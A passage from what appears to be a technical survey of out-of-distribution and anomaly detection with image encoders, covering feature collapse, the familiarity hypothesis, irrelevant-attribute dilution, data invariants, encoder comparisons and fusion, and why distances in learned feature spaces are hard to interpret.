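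With the nearest-neighbour score in the second stage, the filter reduced the ResNet's out-of-domain FPR@95 from 25.8% to 2.5% and hardly changed the in-domain figure (64.4% to 64.3%). The drawback is that the first stage will reject about 1% of normal images, however good the second stage is. The filter also depends on clean training data. The rock dataset included a picture of a marble countertop, and such outliers pushed the distance threshold so high that the out-of-domain FPR@95 was still 52.5%. Lowering the threshold so that only 98% of training images passed reduced it to 27.9%.

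Very large pretrained encoders may also have been trained on the supposed anomalies. *Beyond Proposals* (2026), which uses a later DINO model to detect unknown objects, warns that a benchmark's "unknown" label no longer guarantees that the category was absent from the encoder's pretraining data. To address this concern, Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays, which they considered outside DINOv2's training data. With colon tissue as the normal data, frozen DINOv2 had an FPR@95 of 0.1% on the X-rays, which is reassuring, although nobody audited the pretraining images.

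### Measuring and repairing the loss

A follow-up paper, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), measured the effective rank of the features on eight narrow datasets. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary appreciably. The ResNet-50 used has 2,048 features, but on six of the datasets the effective rank was close to the number of training classes. The colon network, for example, was trained on six classes and had an effective rank of 5.2. Collapse was much milder for photographs of rocks and garbage, where images within a class differ widely.

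Some signal survived even on the six collapsed datasets. In 28 of 30 data splits, OOD images on average had more of their feature vector outside the main class directions than normal images did. This may be why the Mahalanobis score, which gives extra weight to directions where normal features vary little, did much better than the softmax score at detecting out-of-domain images.

The follow-up paper also tests a way to keep domain information during training. The method takes the DINOv2 features of each training image and removes the directions that separate the class averages. What remains, $u(x)$, mostly reflects things like style and texture. The network then learns to predict $u(x)$ from $z$ as well as to classify the image, with the loss

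$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos(h(z),u(x))\big],$$

where $h$ is a small extra network that developers discard after training. The second term gives the encoder a reason to keep properties that the class labels alone would not.

With the Mahalanobis score, the extra training reduced the ResNet's out-of-domain FPR@95 from 25.6% to 13.9%. The network design and the score stayed the same, so the improvement came from the features. Frozen DINOv2 reached 1.1%, so the extra training closed slightly less than half the gap. The in-domain rate also fell from 70.1% to 59.1%, but a detector that flags 59% of normal images would be useless for most purposes.

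### The familiarity hypothesis

Lost domain information can't explain the in-domain failures, because a new class of satellite photograph shares its domain with the known ones. To catch the new class, a detector has to detect either something new in the picture or the absence of every known class's features. Dietterich and Guyer argue that detectors based on a classifier's logits mostly rely on the absence of known features, a claim they call the familiarity hypothesis. A network that has learned to recognise roofs and roads may have no feature for a river, but a river will activate few of its roof and road features, so no class gets a large logit.

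One piece of evidence for the hypothesis is that new objects tend to produce short feature vectors. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) found that the length of $z$ grew substantially more during training for known classes than for unknown ones. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, Dietterich and Guyer found that images of those classes activated an average of about ten features above a threshold of 1, while images of the other four classes activated about six.

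To check that the missing features belonged to the object and not its background, they used the blurring experiment behind the analysis of image 838. A presence feature weakens when the object is blurred, and an absence feature strengthens. Each can have a positive or negative weight in a class's logit, which gives four types:

| | Positive weight | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens when the object is blurred | Positive presence: logit falls | Negative presence: logit rises |
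| Strengthens when the object is blurred | Positive absence: logit rises | Negative absence: logit falls |

If the familiarity hypothesis is right, a new object should affect the logit much as blurring a known object does, mainly through positive presence and negative absence features. Across all 857 images of new objects, positive presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in the anomaly score. In the images with the lowest anomaly scores, these features were stronger than usual for the predicted class, so the detector scored the new objects as familiar.

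Part of this result follows from the score itself, since a logit is a weighted sum and can be low because features with positive weights are weak. The experiment also shows that the weak features are ones that respond to the object. But it leaves out features that blurring barely changed, so it may have missed some contribution from unfamiliar features. For example, a feature that responds to sofas but never to trains would not count as any of the four types for the train class, even if it lowered the train logit when a sofa appeared.

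### Three predictions

One of the three predictions Dietterich and Guyer derived from the hypothesis was that the maximum logit would outperform the Mahalanobis score, because each logit concentrates on the features that matter for its own class, while the Mahalanobis score uses the same covariance matrix for every class. They found AUROCs of 0.883 for the maximum logit and 0.597 for the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-10, and 0.757 and 0.540 on CIFAR-100.

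This ranking doesn't hold for all encoders. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) tested a vision transformer with ImageNet-1K as the normal data. The Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.810 for the maximum softmax score, and a repaired version of Mahalanobis did slightly better. The paper didn't report the maximum logit, so the comparison isn't exact. A good Mahalanobis result is also consistent with the familiarity hypothesis, because when familiar features are missing, $z$ moves away from the class means, which a distance score can detect.

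Another prediction was that hiding a known object would cause false alarms. When Dietterich and Guyer compared ordinary pictures of known and new objects, the AUROC was 0.671. After they blurred the known objects, it fell to 0.540, so the detector could barely tell them from new ones. A dog mostly hidden behind a fence could also trigger a false alarm. However, blurring adds something unusual to the picture, so a detector that responded to novelty might have made the same mistake. Covering the object with another familiar one would be a better test.

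Auxiliary classes are extra labelled classes that the detector's users don't need to recognise. The prediction with the most practical value was that training on them would give the encoder more specific features, and so make it easier to notice when the features of a known class are missing. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as new. They trained one network on just the known classes and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80, whose logits they ignored when scoring images. Auxiliary training raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

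The features became more specialised with auxiliary training. With ordinary training, most were active on 30–50% of images of the known classes, and none on fewer than 20%. With auxiliary training, many were active much less often, including five that were active on 2% of images or fewer. New objects still activated fewer features than known objects did, so the detector was still relying on familiarity.

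Auxiliary classes counteract the information loss described by the collapse theorem, because a property that doesn't separate the original ten classes may be needed to separate ninety. But the second network was also trained on nine times as many images, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data. And the new classes came from the same dataset as the auxiliary ones, so the benefit could be smaller for objects that don't resemble anything in the auxiliary set.

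### A new object beside a familiar one

Dietterich and Guyer expect a detector based on familiarity to miss an unfamiliar object when a familiar one is in the same picture, although they didn't test this. If an unfamiliar machine stands next to a dog, the dog activates all the usual dog features and the top logit is high, even if the machine activates few learned features. They suggest finding the objects in the picture first and scoring each one separately. They also propose training a network to recognise generally interesting regions and flagging any region that activates too few learned features.

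Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, took up the idea of looking for parts of the input that the encoder can't account for. They use a B-cos network, whose whole computation for a given input reduces to multiplying the input by a single set of weights, $v(x)$. Training encourages these weights to line up with the parts of the input that the network uses. Their novelty score measures how far the weights and the input point in different directions:

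$$s_{\text{novel}}(x) = 1-\cos(v(x),x).$$

Suppose an image has two equally bright regions, so that $x=(1,1)$. If the network uses both equally, then $v=(1,1)$ and the novelty score is 0. If it uses only the region with the dog, then $v=(1,0)$ and the score is about 0.29. The machine in the other region raises the score even though the dog looks normal. But an ordinary lawn would also raise the score if the network didn't use that region, so a high score doesn't always mean the image contains a new object.

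Sivaprasad and Fritz add the novelty score to a familiarity score based on the distance to the two nearest normal images. On eight benchmarks, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.939 for the best earlier method. They report the average as 0.953, but that doesn't match their eight individual results. They also report about 40% fewer errors after adding the novelty score, though they call them false positives in some places and false negatives in others.

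The gain was larger on MVTec, which contains photographs of manufactured items with small defects. There the AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.893. PatchCore, which compares small patches of an image with patches from normal images, still did better, with 0.991. It has no novelty score, so an encoder that keeps fine local detail seems to be the better solution for small defects. But PatchCore did poorly on new kinds of object, with an AUROC of 0.672 on CIFAR-10.

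Sivaprasad and Fritz also had to choose which layer to apply the novelty score to. They used the raw image for small defects, a middle layer for very different objects and a late layer for similar ones. A developer who doesn't know what kind of anomaly to expect would have to guess which layer to use.

### Tests on newer encoders

Even if an unfamiliar feature reaches $z$, it may not show in the logits. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) note in *COSTARR* that many features have a weight close to zero for each class, because those features matter only for other classes. A new object can activate them strongly and barely change the top logit. In one of their examples, the top logit averaged 8.96 for images of a known class and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to that class.

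Rabinowitz and colleagues' COSTARR score compares an image with the average for its predicted class, using both the original features and the features after multiplication by the class weights. It then multiplies this similarity by the rescaled top logit. They tested it on five encoders, with ImageNet as the known data. The figures below are for NINCO, a set of images chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet's classes. They measure how well a method both classifies known images and rejects unknown ones, and higher is better.

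| Method | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.706 |
| Similarity, weighted features only | 0.365 | 0.807 |
| Similarity, original features only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
| Similarity, both | 0.690 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR score | 0.699 | 0.812 |

On Hiera-H, a large vision transformer, using the weighted features achieved nearly all of the improvement over the maximum logit, even though the weighting reduces the influence of the features that the logits supposedly hide. Comparing the pattern of features with the class average therefore seems to have mattered more than recovering hidden features. The weighted features did much worse on ResNet-50, but that version of the method also used similarity to choose the class, so the low figure may partly reflect wrong classifications. These results also can't show whether the new objects were detected because familiar features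 were missing or because unfamiliar ones were present, since either can lower the similarity.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also question the observation that new objects have shorter feature vectors. Some of these researchers had found longer vectors for new objects in earlier work, and lengths vary by class. The familiarity hypothesis doesn't strictly depend on length, since an image can lack the features of its predicted class while activating other features.

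Oh and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a vision transformer's ImageNet features. This type of network rewrites a feature vector as a combination of a few entries from a much larger set. Theirs replaced the transformer's 768 features with 7,680, and at most 128 of these could be active for any one image. Each ImageNet class had its own core features, with little overlap between classes.

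OOD images activated the core features of their predicted class, but more weakly than real members of the class did, and they hardly activated the core features of other classes. For example, some nature photographs that the network classified as plant pots activated the plant-pot features but not the rosehip ones. The familiarity hypothesis predicts this pattern, which explains why the network picked that class and how a detector could use the weaker activation to flag the images as OOD.

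Oh and colleagues built a detector that uses only core features. It divides each activation by their total to remove the effect of overall strength, then compares the resulting pattern with the average pattern for the class. Its average AUROC was 0.873, about the same as the Mahalanobis score on the full feature vector. Familiar features therefore contain enough information to match a strong detector, and the pattern in which they weaken is informative as well as their overall strength. But the sparse autoencoder learned its 7,680 features from ImageNet alone, so it is unlikely to have features for things that ImageNet doesn't contain. The experiment is good evidence that familiar features go missing, but it could easily have missed new ones.

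## When a representation carries too much

An encoder that keeps as much information as possible might preserve what training on known classes throws away, but the extra information can make anomalies harder to detect. Hoshen (2023) gives an example in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*. Suppose the normal images show birds of many species, in many poses and against many backgrounds, and the anomalies are birds with very long beaks. The representation has to include beak length, though nobody knows this in advance. An encoder that records many attributes is more likely to capture it, but ordinary variation in the other attributes can then hide the unusual beaks.

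### The no-free-lunch argument

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, turn this idea into a toy model, which generalises the earlier example with 512 features. Each input has $d$ independent attributes. In normal inputs, every attribute follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Anomalies are the same except that the mean of the first attribute is $\Delta$. The detector knows the normal distribution exactly and flags inputs with a low probability density, which amounts to flagging those with a large squared distance from the centre:

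$$\lVert x\rVert^2 = x_1^2+x_2^2+\dots+x_d^2.$$

For normal inputs, this score has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. For anomalies, the mean is $d+\Delta^2$. The anomaly therefore adds the same amount to the score however many attributes there are, while the random variation keeps growing. If the threshold is $d+y\sqrt{2d}$, where $y$ sets the false-alarm rate, then for large $d$

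$$\text{share of anomalies caught} \;\approx\; \text{false-alarm rate} + \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{4\pi d}}\,e^{-y^2/2}.$$

The last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. With enough irrelevant attributes, the detector does no better than flagging inputs at random.

Suppose the relevant attribute shifts by three standard deviations and the threshold flags 5% of normal inputs. The exact results are:

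| Irrelevant attributes | Normal score, mean ± SD | Anomaly score, mean | Anomalies caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 ± 1.4 | 10 | 85% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 2 ± 2.0 | 11 | 77% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 11 ± 4.7 | 20 | 47% | 0.85 |
| 100 | 101 ± 14.2 | 110 | 16% | 0.67 |

Anomalies score 9 points higher than normal inputs on average in every row. With one irrelevant attribute, this gap is 4.5 standard deviations of normal inputs' scores, but with a hundred it is only about 0.6.

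Reiss and colleagues found the same pattern in the Pima medical dataset, treating healthy patients as normal and patients with diabetes as anomalies. They added the eight attributes to a nearest-neighbour detector's input one at a time, starting with the most relevant. The AUROC rose until the fourth attribute and fell with each one after that. Someone without examples of diabetes would not have known where to stop. The damage can be mild, though. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) cites a result from the benchmark ADBench, in which increasing a table's number of columns by half with random ones lowered the AUROC of unsupervised detectors by at most about 10%.

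The toy model's $1/\sqrt{d}$ decline comes from adding up all the attributes. A detector that flags an input when any single attribute is extreme would catch 35% of the anomalies in the last row, at the same false-alarm rate. Irrelevant attributes still make this detector less sensitive, because each one adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold for every attribute must be stricter. The detector also works best when the anomaly lies along one coordinate, which may not be the case for learned features.

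The model also assumes that the anomaly changes only one attribute. If instead one attribute in every ten shifts by three standard deviations, adding attributes makes detection easier, because the difference in mean scores grows with $d$ and the random variation only with $\sqrt{d}$. A completely new kind of object may well change many attributes, so a larger representation won't necessarily be worse at detecting it.

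*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves a different no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns learning from samples. If the family of possible distributions is flexible enough, no learning method can guarantee a low error on all of them. The detector in the toy model doesn't have to learn from samples, because it is given the exact normal distribution.

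### Cars and faces

Reiss and colleagues then tested image encoders on Cars3D (images of 3D car models), RaFD (photographs of people with different expressions) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities). For each attribute, they treated one value as normal and all others as anomalous. One test, for example, might treat happy faces as normal and every other expression as an anomaly. They scored each image by its distance to the ten nearest normal images. They also trained a linear probe on the same features, using examples of the anomalies.

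The AUROC figures below, in percent, are for DINO, a network that learned from images without labels.

| Dataset | Attribute | Nearest neighbour | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | Camera elevation | 77.4 | 83.7 |
| Cars3D | Rotation | 91.1 | 97.3 |
| Cars3D | Car model | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| RaFD | Head angle | 99.9 | 100 |
| RaFD | Identity | 100 | 100 |
| RaFD | Expression | 60.0 | 89.2 |
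| CelebA | Hair colour | 58.5 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | Hair style | 55.3 | 84.6 |
| CelebA | Beard style | 60.6 | 94.2 |

The detector was nearly perfect on car models and identities but did little better than chance on beards, even though the probe easily predicted beard style from the features. The detector and the probe both did poorly on camera elevation, so some of the detector's failure there probably comes from the encoder.

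The gap between the columns shows that the distance score doesn't use all the available information. It doesn't prove that irrelevant attributes are the reason, because nobody removed them here to see whether detection improved. Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since discarding irrelevant directions raised the AUROC of their Mahalanobis score. The more expressive encoder, DINO, still had a higher average AUROC than CSI, a network trained from scratch on the normal images alone. This was true on all three datasets, with both the nearest-neighbour score and the probe.

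In a harder version of the test, one value of the relevant attribute was anomalous and all the others were normal. To improve detection, Reiss and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder to classify the normal images by that attribute. For facial expressions, this raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 54.7% with ordinary ImageNet features to 70.8%. The probe reached 97.9%, so the distance score still didn't use most of the relevant information in the features.

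Training the encoder on the wrong attribute, head angle, lowered the AUROC for detecting new identities from 97.5% with ordinary features to 72.8%. The probe still scored 100% on identity, so the information was there, but identity counted for less in the distance. Reiss and colleagues attribute such drops to the representation becoming insufficient, which does not fit this result.

### Normality as whatever stays constant

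A detector that can't give every attribute equal weight needs a rule for weighting them. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2021) proposes giving the most weight to whatever stays constant in the training data. If every training image shows a white pentagon pointing the same way, a rotated pentagon is anomalous. If the training images show many shapes, all upright, the number of sides varies, so an upright pentagon is normal even if no training image contained one.

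This differs from flagging whatever is rare. In a collection of dog photographs, a detector based on probability density may flag a Norwegian Lundehund because the breed is uncommon. But the Lundehund has all the features that the other dogs share, so it doesn't violate anything that stays constant across the collection.

Doorenbos and colleagues define an invariant as a function $g$ of the features that is zero for every training image but not for every possible input. Real data are noisy, so they settle for functions that stay close to zero. They look for $g_1, g_2, \dots$ that minimise the average of $g_k(z)^2$ over the training set. Each function must change at a fixed rate as the features change, since otherwise the method could make $g$ small simply by shrinking it, and each must respond to a different direction from the others. The anomaly score compares the test error with the average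 training error $e_k$:

$$s(x)=\sum_k \frac{g_k(z)^2}{e_k}.$$

If the functions are linear apart from a constant offset, the solution is principal component analysis with the components ordered from lowest variance to highest. The best invariant is the direction in which the training features vary least, and $e_k$ is the variance in that direction. The total score is then the squared Mahalanobis distance from the training mean. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Moving an input 1 unit from the mean adds 0.01 to the score in the first direction and 100 in the second.

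This weighting helps with the problem in the toy model only when the anomaly changes an attribute that is nearly constant. A shift of a given size along a low-variance direction amounts to many standard deviations, and a shift of 30 standard deviations would stand out even among a hundred irrelevant attributes. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't help if the anomaly changes an attribute that already varies a lot, such as expression in a varied set of faces. The toy model describes the situation after this weighting, when every direction has the same variance.

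To test the idea, Doorenbos and colleagues restricted the score to some of the principal components in four experiments. When they started with the lowest-variance components, performance levelled off once those included covered as little as 3% of the variance, compared with more than 80% when they started with the highest-variance ones. This supports the emphasis on low-variance directions, although 3% of the variance can include a large share of the components, because each low-variance component contributes so little.

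Across 73 experiments on photographs, product defects and medical images, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 86.8% AUROC with a standard ImageNet network, while a nearest-neighbour detector averaged 84.1% with the same type of network. The difference was largest in the experiment with CIFAR-10 as normal and house numbers as anomalies, where the Mahalanobis detector scored 94.3% and the nearest-neighbour detector scored 57.4%.

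A quantity that stays constant across the data can be a nonlinear function of the features. For example, if two features always lie on a circle, each of them varies, and so does every weighted sum of them, but the distance from the centre stays the same. *Learning Non-Linear Invariants for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) trains a network to find such relationships.

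### Who decides which constants matter

Some of the properties that stay constant across a training set are accidental. If a hospital took all its normal scans with one machine, the machine's noise pattern is as constant as the anatomy, and a detector may flag every scan from a new machine. Doorenbos and colleagues accept that the data alone can't determine which constants matter. They assume that a set of general features supplies the context, so in practice whoever picks the encoder decides which constants matter.

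Doorenbos and colleagues' definition also excludes some useful tasks. As they added more CIFAR-10 classes to the training set, the object's class was no longer constant, and their detector flagged fewer images of new classes, though it still flagged house numbers and handwritten digits. They consider this correct behaviour and argue that CIFAR-100 is not a suitable source of anomalies for an unlabelled CIFAR-10 training set. But a clinic that wants to catch a new disease among many known ones would still need a detector that flags new classes.

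*Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical companies that look for anomalies in the same footage of cars. One wants to find new car models and the other wants to find unusual driving, so each company's anomalies are false alarms for the other. An encoder can't learn which kind of anomaly matters from normal footage alone, however much of it there is.

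Someone therefore has to supply the missing information, for example by specifying which variation to ignore. *Covariant Contrastive Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this for a statistical test for small signals against a known background. Real signals and nuisance shifts in the background both raised the test statistic, so the test could not reliably distinguish them. After the researchers added the nuisance parameters to the test and adapted the representation to them, the test could account for those shifts and still detect the signals.

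When experts know what tends to go wrong, Hoshen recommends the opposite approach of building the representation from the attributes they expect to matter, such as speed and pose in security footage. In scientific discovery, there may be no experts with that knowledge. Hoshen poses a simpler challenge of the same kind by asking which image in ImageNet is the most anomalous. The question has no clear answer until someone decides what counts as unusual.

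### Comparing pretrained encoders

Most developers decide how much detail to keep indirectly, by choosing a pretrained encoder. Masked autoencoders (MAE) are a useful test of whether keeping more detail helps, because they are trained to reconstruct hidden patches of an image, which rewards keeping local detail. *Do Diffusion Models Know What They Don’t Know in Representation Space?* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues) compares MAE with DINO and DINOv2, using ImageNet-1K as the normal data and a nearest-neighbour score. The average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 66.6% for MAE, 87.3% for DINO and 93.1% for DINOv2. MAE did well on textures (89.0%) but slightly worse than guessing on nature photographs (48.0%).

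Reiss and colleagues (2022) suggest a reason. Images that are close together in MAE's feature space tend to share colours, while images that are close in DINO's tend to show the same kind of thing. Too much detail is probably not the whole explanation, because MAE features also do worse than DINO's in linear probing, where the classifier could learn to ignore irrelevant detail.

CLIP has a different weakness, which comes from learning to match images with their captions. Training on a caption like "a bird on a branch" does little to make the encoder keep the details that distinguish one species from another. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested frozen encoders on ImageNet-1K and reported FPR@95, the share of anomalies accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images. DINOv2 averaged 29.3% on four standard OOD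 datasets, while SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, averaged 54.2%.

The size of DINOv2's advantage is uncertain on harder tests. The same paper reports an FPR@95 of 8.9% for the difficult datasets ImageNet-O and NINCO together, while Ding and colleagues report 57.6% on ImageNet-O alone, also with a nearest-neighbour score. These figures would conflict even if the error on NINCO were zero, so the two experiments must have differed in some important way.

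Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K lowered the average AUROC only slightly, from 92.7% to 92.2%. The average FPR@95 improved by about one percentage point because of better results on textures.

The number of features may also matter. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) found that density-based detection worked slightly less well on convolutional networks with 2,048 to 2,560 features than on transformers with fewer. The toy model predicts this, but the networks also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of features.

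### Small defects

These comparisons mostly concern whole images. A scratch on a metal part may hardly affect a vector summarising the whole image, so industrial detectors usually compare features patch by patch. In *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors*, Zhai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) paste artificial defects into normal images and train a small network to turn a frozen encoder's features for the damaged images back into those for the originals. At test time, each patch's score is the distance between its features and the network's corrected version, and the ten highest patch scores determine the image's score.

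With one normal training image per product on MVTec, the AUROC was 96.1% for DINOv3, 95.2% for DINOv2, 87.8% for SigLIP and 79.0% for CLIP. The tenth layer of DINOv3 did best overall, and the sixth and twelfth did worse, so the final layer of an encoder isn't always the best one.

The detector learns from the artificial defects what kind of change to look for, but not everything it should ignore. On photographs of circuit boards, it flagged stains on the platform underneath. DINOv3 had kept the information about the stains, and the detector hadn't been trained to ignore everything except the board.

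### Diagnosing an encoder without anomalies

Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, tries to predict which anomalies an encoder will reveal, using two diagnostics that require only normal images. For each encoder, Bhuyan first trains a diffusion model on the features of normal images. The model assigns every image a log-likelihood, $\ell$, which is lower when the features look less typical.

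The first, $\eta^2$, is the share of the variation in $\ell$ that class membership explains:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variation of }\ell\text{ between classes}}{\text{total variation of }\ell}.$$

$\eta^2$ is 0 if all classes have the same average log-likelihood, and 1 if the classes differ but all images within each class have the same log-likelihood. Bhuyan reasons that a density model that reflects differences between known classes should also respond to new classes.

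The other diagnostic, $\Delta\mu$, is the average drop in $\ell$ after blurring normal images and adding noise to them. A large drop means that the encoder responds to corruption. The results for CIFAR-10, using features rescaled to equal variance, are:

| Encoder | $\eta^2$ | $\Delta\mu$ | AUROC, new classes | AUROC, corruption | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.096 | 282 | 0.841 | 0.907 | 0.977 |
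| DINOv2 | 0.243 | 81 | 0.963 | 0.568 | 0.859 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.109 | 4,171 | 0.770 | 0.981 | 0.762 |

DINOv2 was best at detecting new classes but barely detected corrupted images, while ResNet-50 was the reverse. CLIP was best at detecting the change of domain to house numbers. DINOv2's weakness matters only if the detector is supposed to flag corrupted images.

Bhuyan calculated how well the diagnostics ranked six models (the three encoders, each with and without rescaling). The rank correlation was 0.771 between $\eta^2$ and the detection of new classes, and 1.0 between $\Delta\mu$ and the detection of corruption. With six models, a correlation of 0.771 or more would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and the two versions of each encoder behave so similarly that there are effectively only three cases. The perfect correlation is less surprising than it looks, because the corruption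 benchmark itself includes blur and noise.

Neither diagnostic predicts how well a model detects domain change. Bhuyan attributes CLIP's success on house numbers to its low $\eta^2$, but ResNet-50 without rescaling had the lowest $\eta^2$ of the six models (0.071) and the worst result on house numbers (0.737).

The diagnostics also depend on the density model used with the encoder. With a nearest-neighbour score on the same features, DINOv2 did better than CLIP on house numbers (0.978 against 0.930), and its AUROC on corruption rose from 0.57 to 0.867. A developer using a different score would need to repeat the diagnosis with it. Neither measure requires anomalies, but $\eta^2$ requires class labels for the normal images, and $\Delta\mu$ requires a guess about which corruptions are likely.

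### Combining encoders

Since each encoder misses something, Bhuyan combines all three. For each encoder, the method calculates the share of normal images that look at least as unusual as the test image. It uses the smallest share as the score, so the score comes from the encoder under which the image looks most unusual. The threshold is set on held-out normal images. The combination's AUROCs were 0.942 on new classes, 0.963 on corruption and 0.951 on house numbers. No single encoder with a diffusion model exceeded 0.94 on all three tests. A single diffusion model trained on the joined features of all three encoders did worse on new classes (0.895) and house numbers (0.927), but slightly better on corruption (0.973).

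Bhuyan proves that the combination catches at least as many anomalies as the best single encoder at the same cut-off. But at that cut-off it also produces more false alarms. If three independent encoders each flag 5% of normal images, together they flag about 14%. To bring the total back to 5%, each can flag only about 1.7%. The experiments show this tradeoff: removing ResNet-50 improved the detection of new classes from 0.943 to 0.953 and of house numbers from 0.951 to 0.963, but reduced the detection of corruption from 0.961 to 0.834.

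## Why distances between features are hard to interpret

Learned features have no units, so raw scores from different encoders are not comparable. Unlike a petal length of 1.4 cm, which means the same thing in any dataset, a feature value of 1.4 has meaning only relative to other values from the same encoder. To combine three encoders, Bhuyan ranked each test image against normal images instead of comparing raw scores.

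Dietterich points out that when features are meaningful measurements, someone can design a suitable distance for them. On 11,888 benchmark datasets built from tables of such measurements, the nearest-neighbour detector was one of the two best methods. But developers have little or no control over the shape of a learned feature space, and Dietterich leaves open whether straight-line distance is valid there.

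### How a change of coordinates reverses a ranking

Suppose normal inputs have two independent features, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Input A has the features (3, 0) and input B has (0, 2). By Euclidean distance from the mean, A looks stranger than B. If we double the second feature of every input, B moves to (0, 4) and looks stranger than A, although only the feature's scale has changed.

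The Mahalanobis distance, which is the square root of the Mahalanobis score, avoids this problem. Doubling the second feature also doubles its standard deviation, so B is still two standard deviations from the mean. More generally, if we multiply every feature vector by an invertible matrix $D$, the covariance becomes $D\Sigma D^\top$ and the changes cancel:

$$(Dz-D\mu)^\top (D\Sigma D^\top)^{-1}(Dz-D\mu) = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

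The cancellation works only for linear changes. Suppose we replace the first of the original features with its hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. This loses no information, because the original value can be computed from the new one. But A's first feature is now 0.995, and its standard deviation across the data is about 0.63, so A is only about 1.6 standard deviations from the mean.

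| Version of the features | Euclidean distance, A and B | Mahalanobis distance, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Second feature doubled | 3 and 4 | 3 and 2 |
| First feature replaced by its tanh | 1.0 and 2 | 1.6 and 2 |

In the last version, an input whose first feature is 300 would also be about 1.6 from the mean. All three versions contain the same information, so none of their rankings is the true one. Using probability densities instead of distances wouldn't help, since densities change with the coordinates too.

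### What training leaves open

A classifier's predictions don't determine which of these versions it learns. If $W$ is the matrix of weights in the final layer, then

$$Wz + b = (WD^{-1})(Dz) + b,$$

so a network with features $Dz$ and weights $WD^{-1}$ computes exactly the same logits as the original. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested how much this can change the distances. Cain trained a small network on handwritten digits, multiplied its features by an invertible matrix and undid the change in the final layer. The predictions stayed the same. But when Cain listed each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors), the old and new lists had an average overlap of 0.72.

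An overlap of 0.72 means that about 16% of the neighbours changed, not 28% as Cain says. The overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list, so two lists of ten with an overlap of 0.72 share about 8.4 neighbours. The effect was larger in a CIFAR-10 network with a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, where 37% of images got a different nearest neighbour. Cain inserted these matrices by hand, so the experiments show how much distances can change while the predictions stay the same, not how much they differ between networks in practice.

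Other parts of the training objective can remove some of this freedom. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied simple recommender models, which learn a vector for each user and each item and multiply the two to predict the user's interest. If the penalty on large weights applies only to the product, one can stretch any axis for the users and shrink it by the same factor for the items without affecting the objective. In one version of the model, such a rescaling can make the cosine similarity between any two different items zero. If the penalty applies to the two sets of vectors separately, as weight decay does, the similarities are unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best ones for comparing meanings.

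*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training objectives that don't constrain the angles between vectors, and that requiring the vectors to have length one during training removes this freedom. Rescaling them to length one only after training, as the nearest-neighbour score does, isn't enough, because stretching an axis changes the vectors' directions as well as their lengths.

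A few dimensions can also dominate the distances in a trained network. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in the later layers of several language models, one to five dimensions drove most of the variation in cosine similarity. In layer 11 of BERT, an early language model, similarities computed with one dimension removed explained less than 5% of the variation in the original similarities.

Cain suggests whitening the features, or rescaling them to have the same variance in every direction. Euclidean distance in the whitened space equals Mahalanobis distance in the original one. In the digits network, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening. Whitening provides a consistent unit, but it doesn't show that one standard deviation matters equally in every direction.

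### Rarity, dissimilarity and risk of error

Someone who calls an input "strange" because its distance is large could mean that such inputs are rare, that the input looks different to a person, or that the model is likely to get it wrong. One of these can be true without the others, even for a simple classifier such as the network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks.

A person can easily tell a dog from a cat in an ordinary photograph, and a network with no label for dogs is certain to mislabel the dog. But the dogs' features overlapped with the cats', so the distance was small. A hairless cat would be rare in the training data and might look odd to a person, yet the network could still label it correctly. A blurry picture that could be an airplane or a truck might be typical of CIFAR-10, but the network could easily mislabel it.

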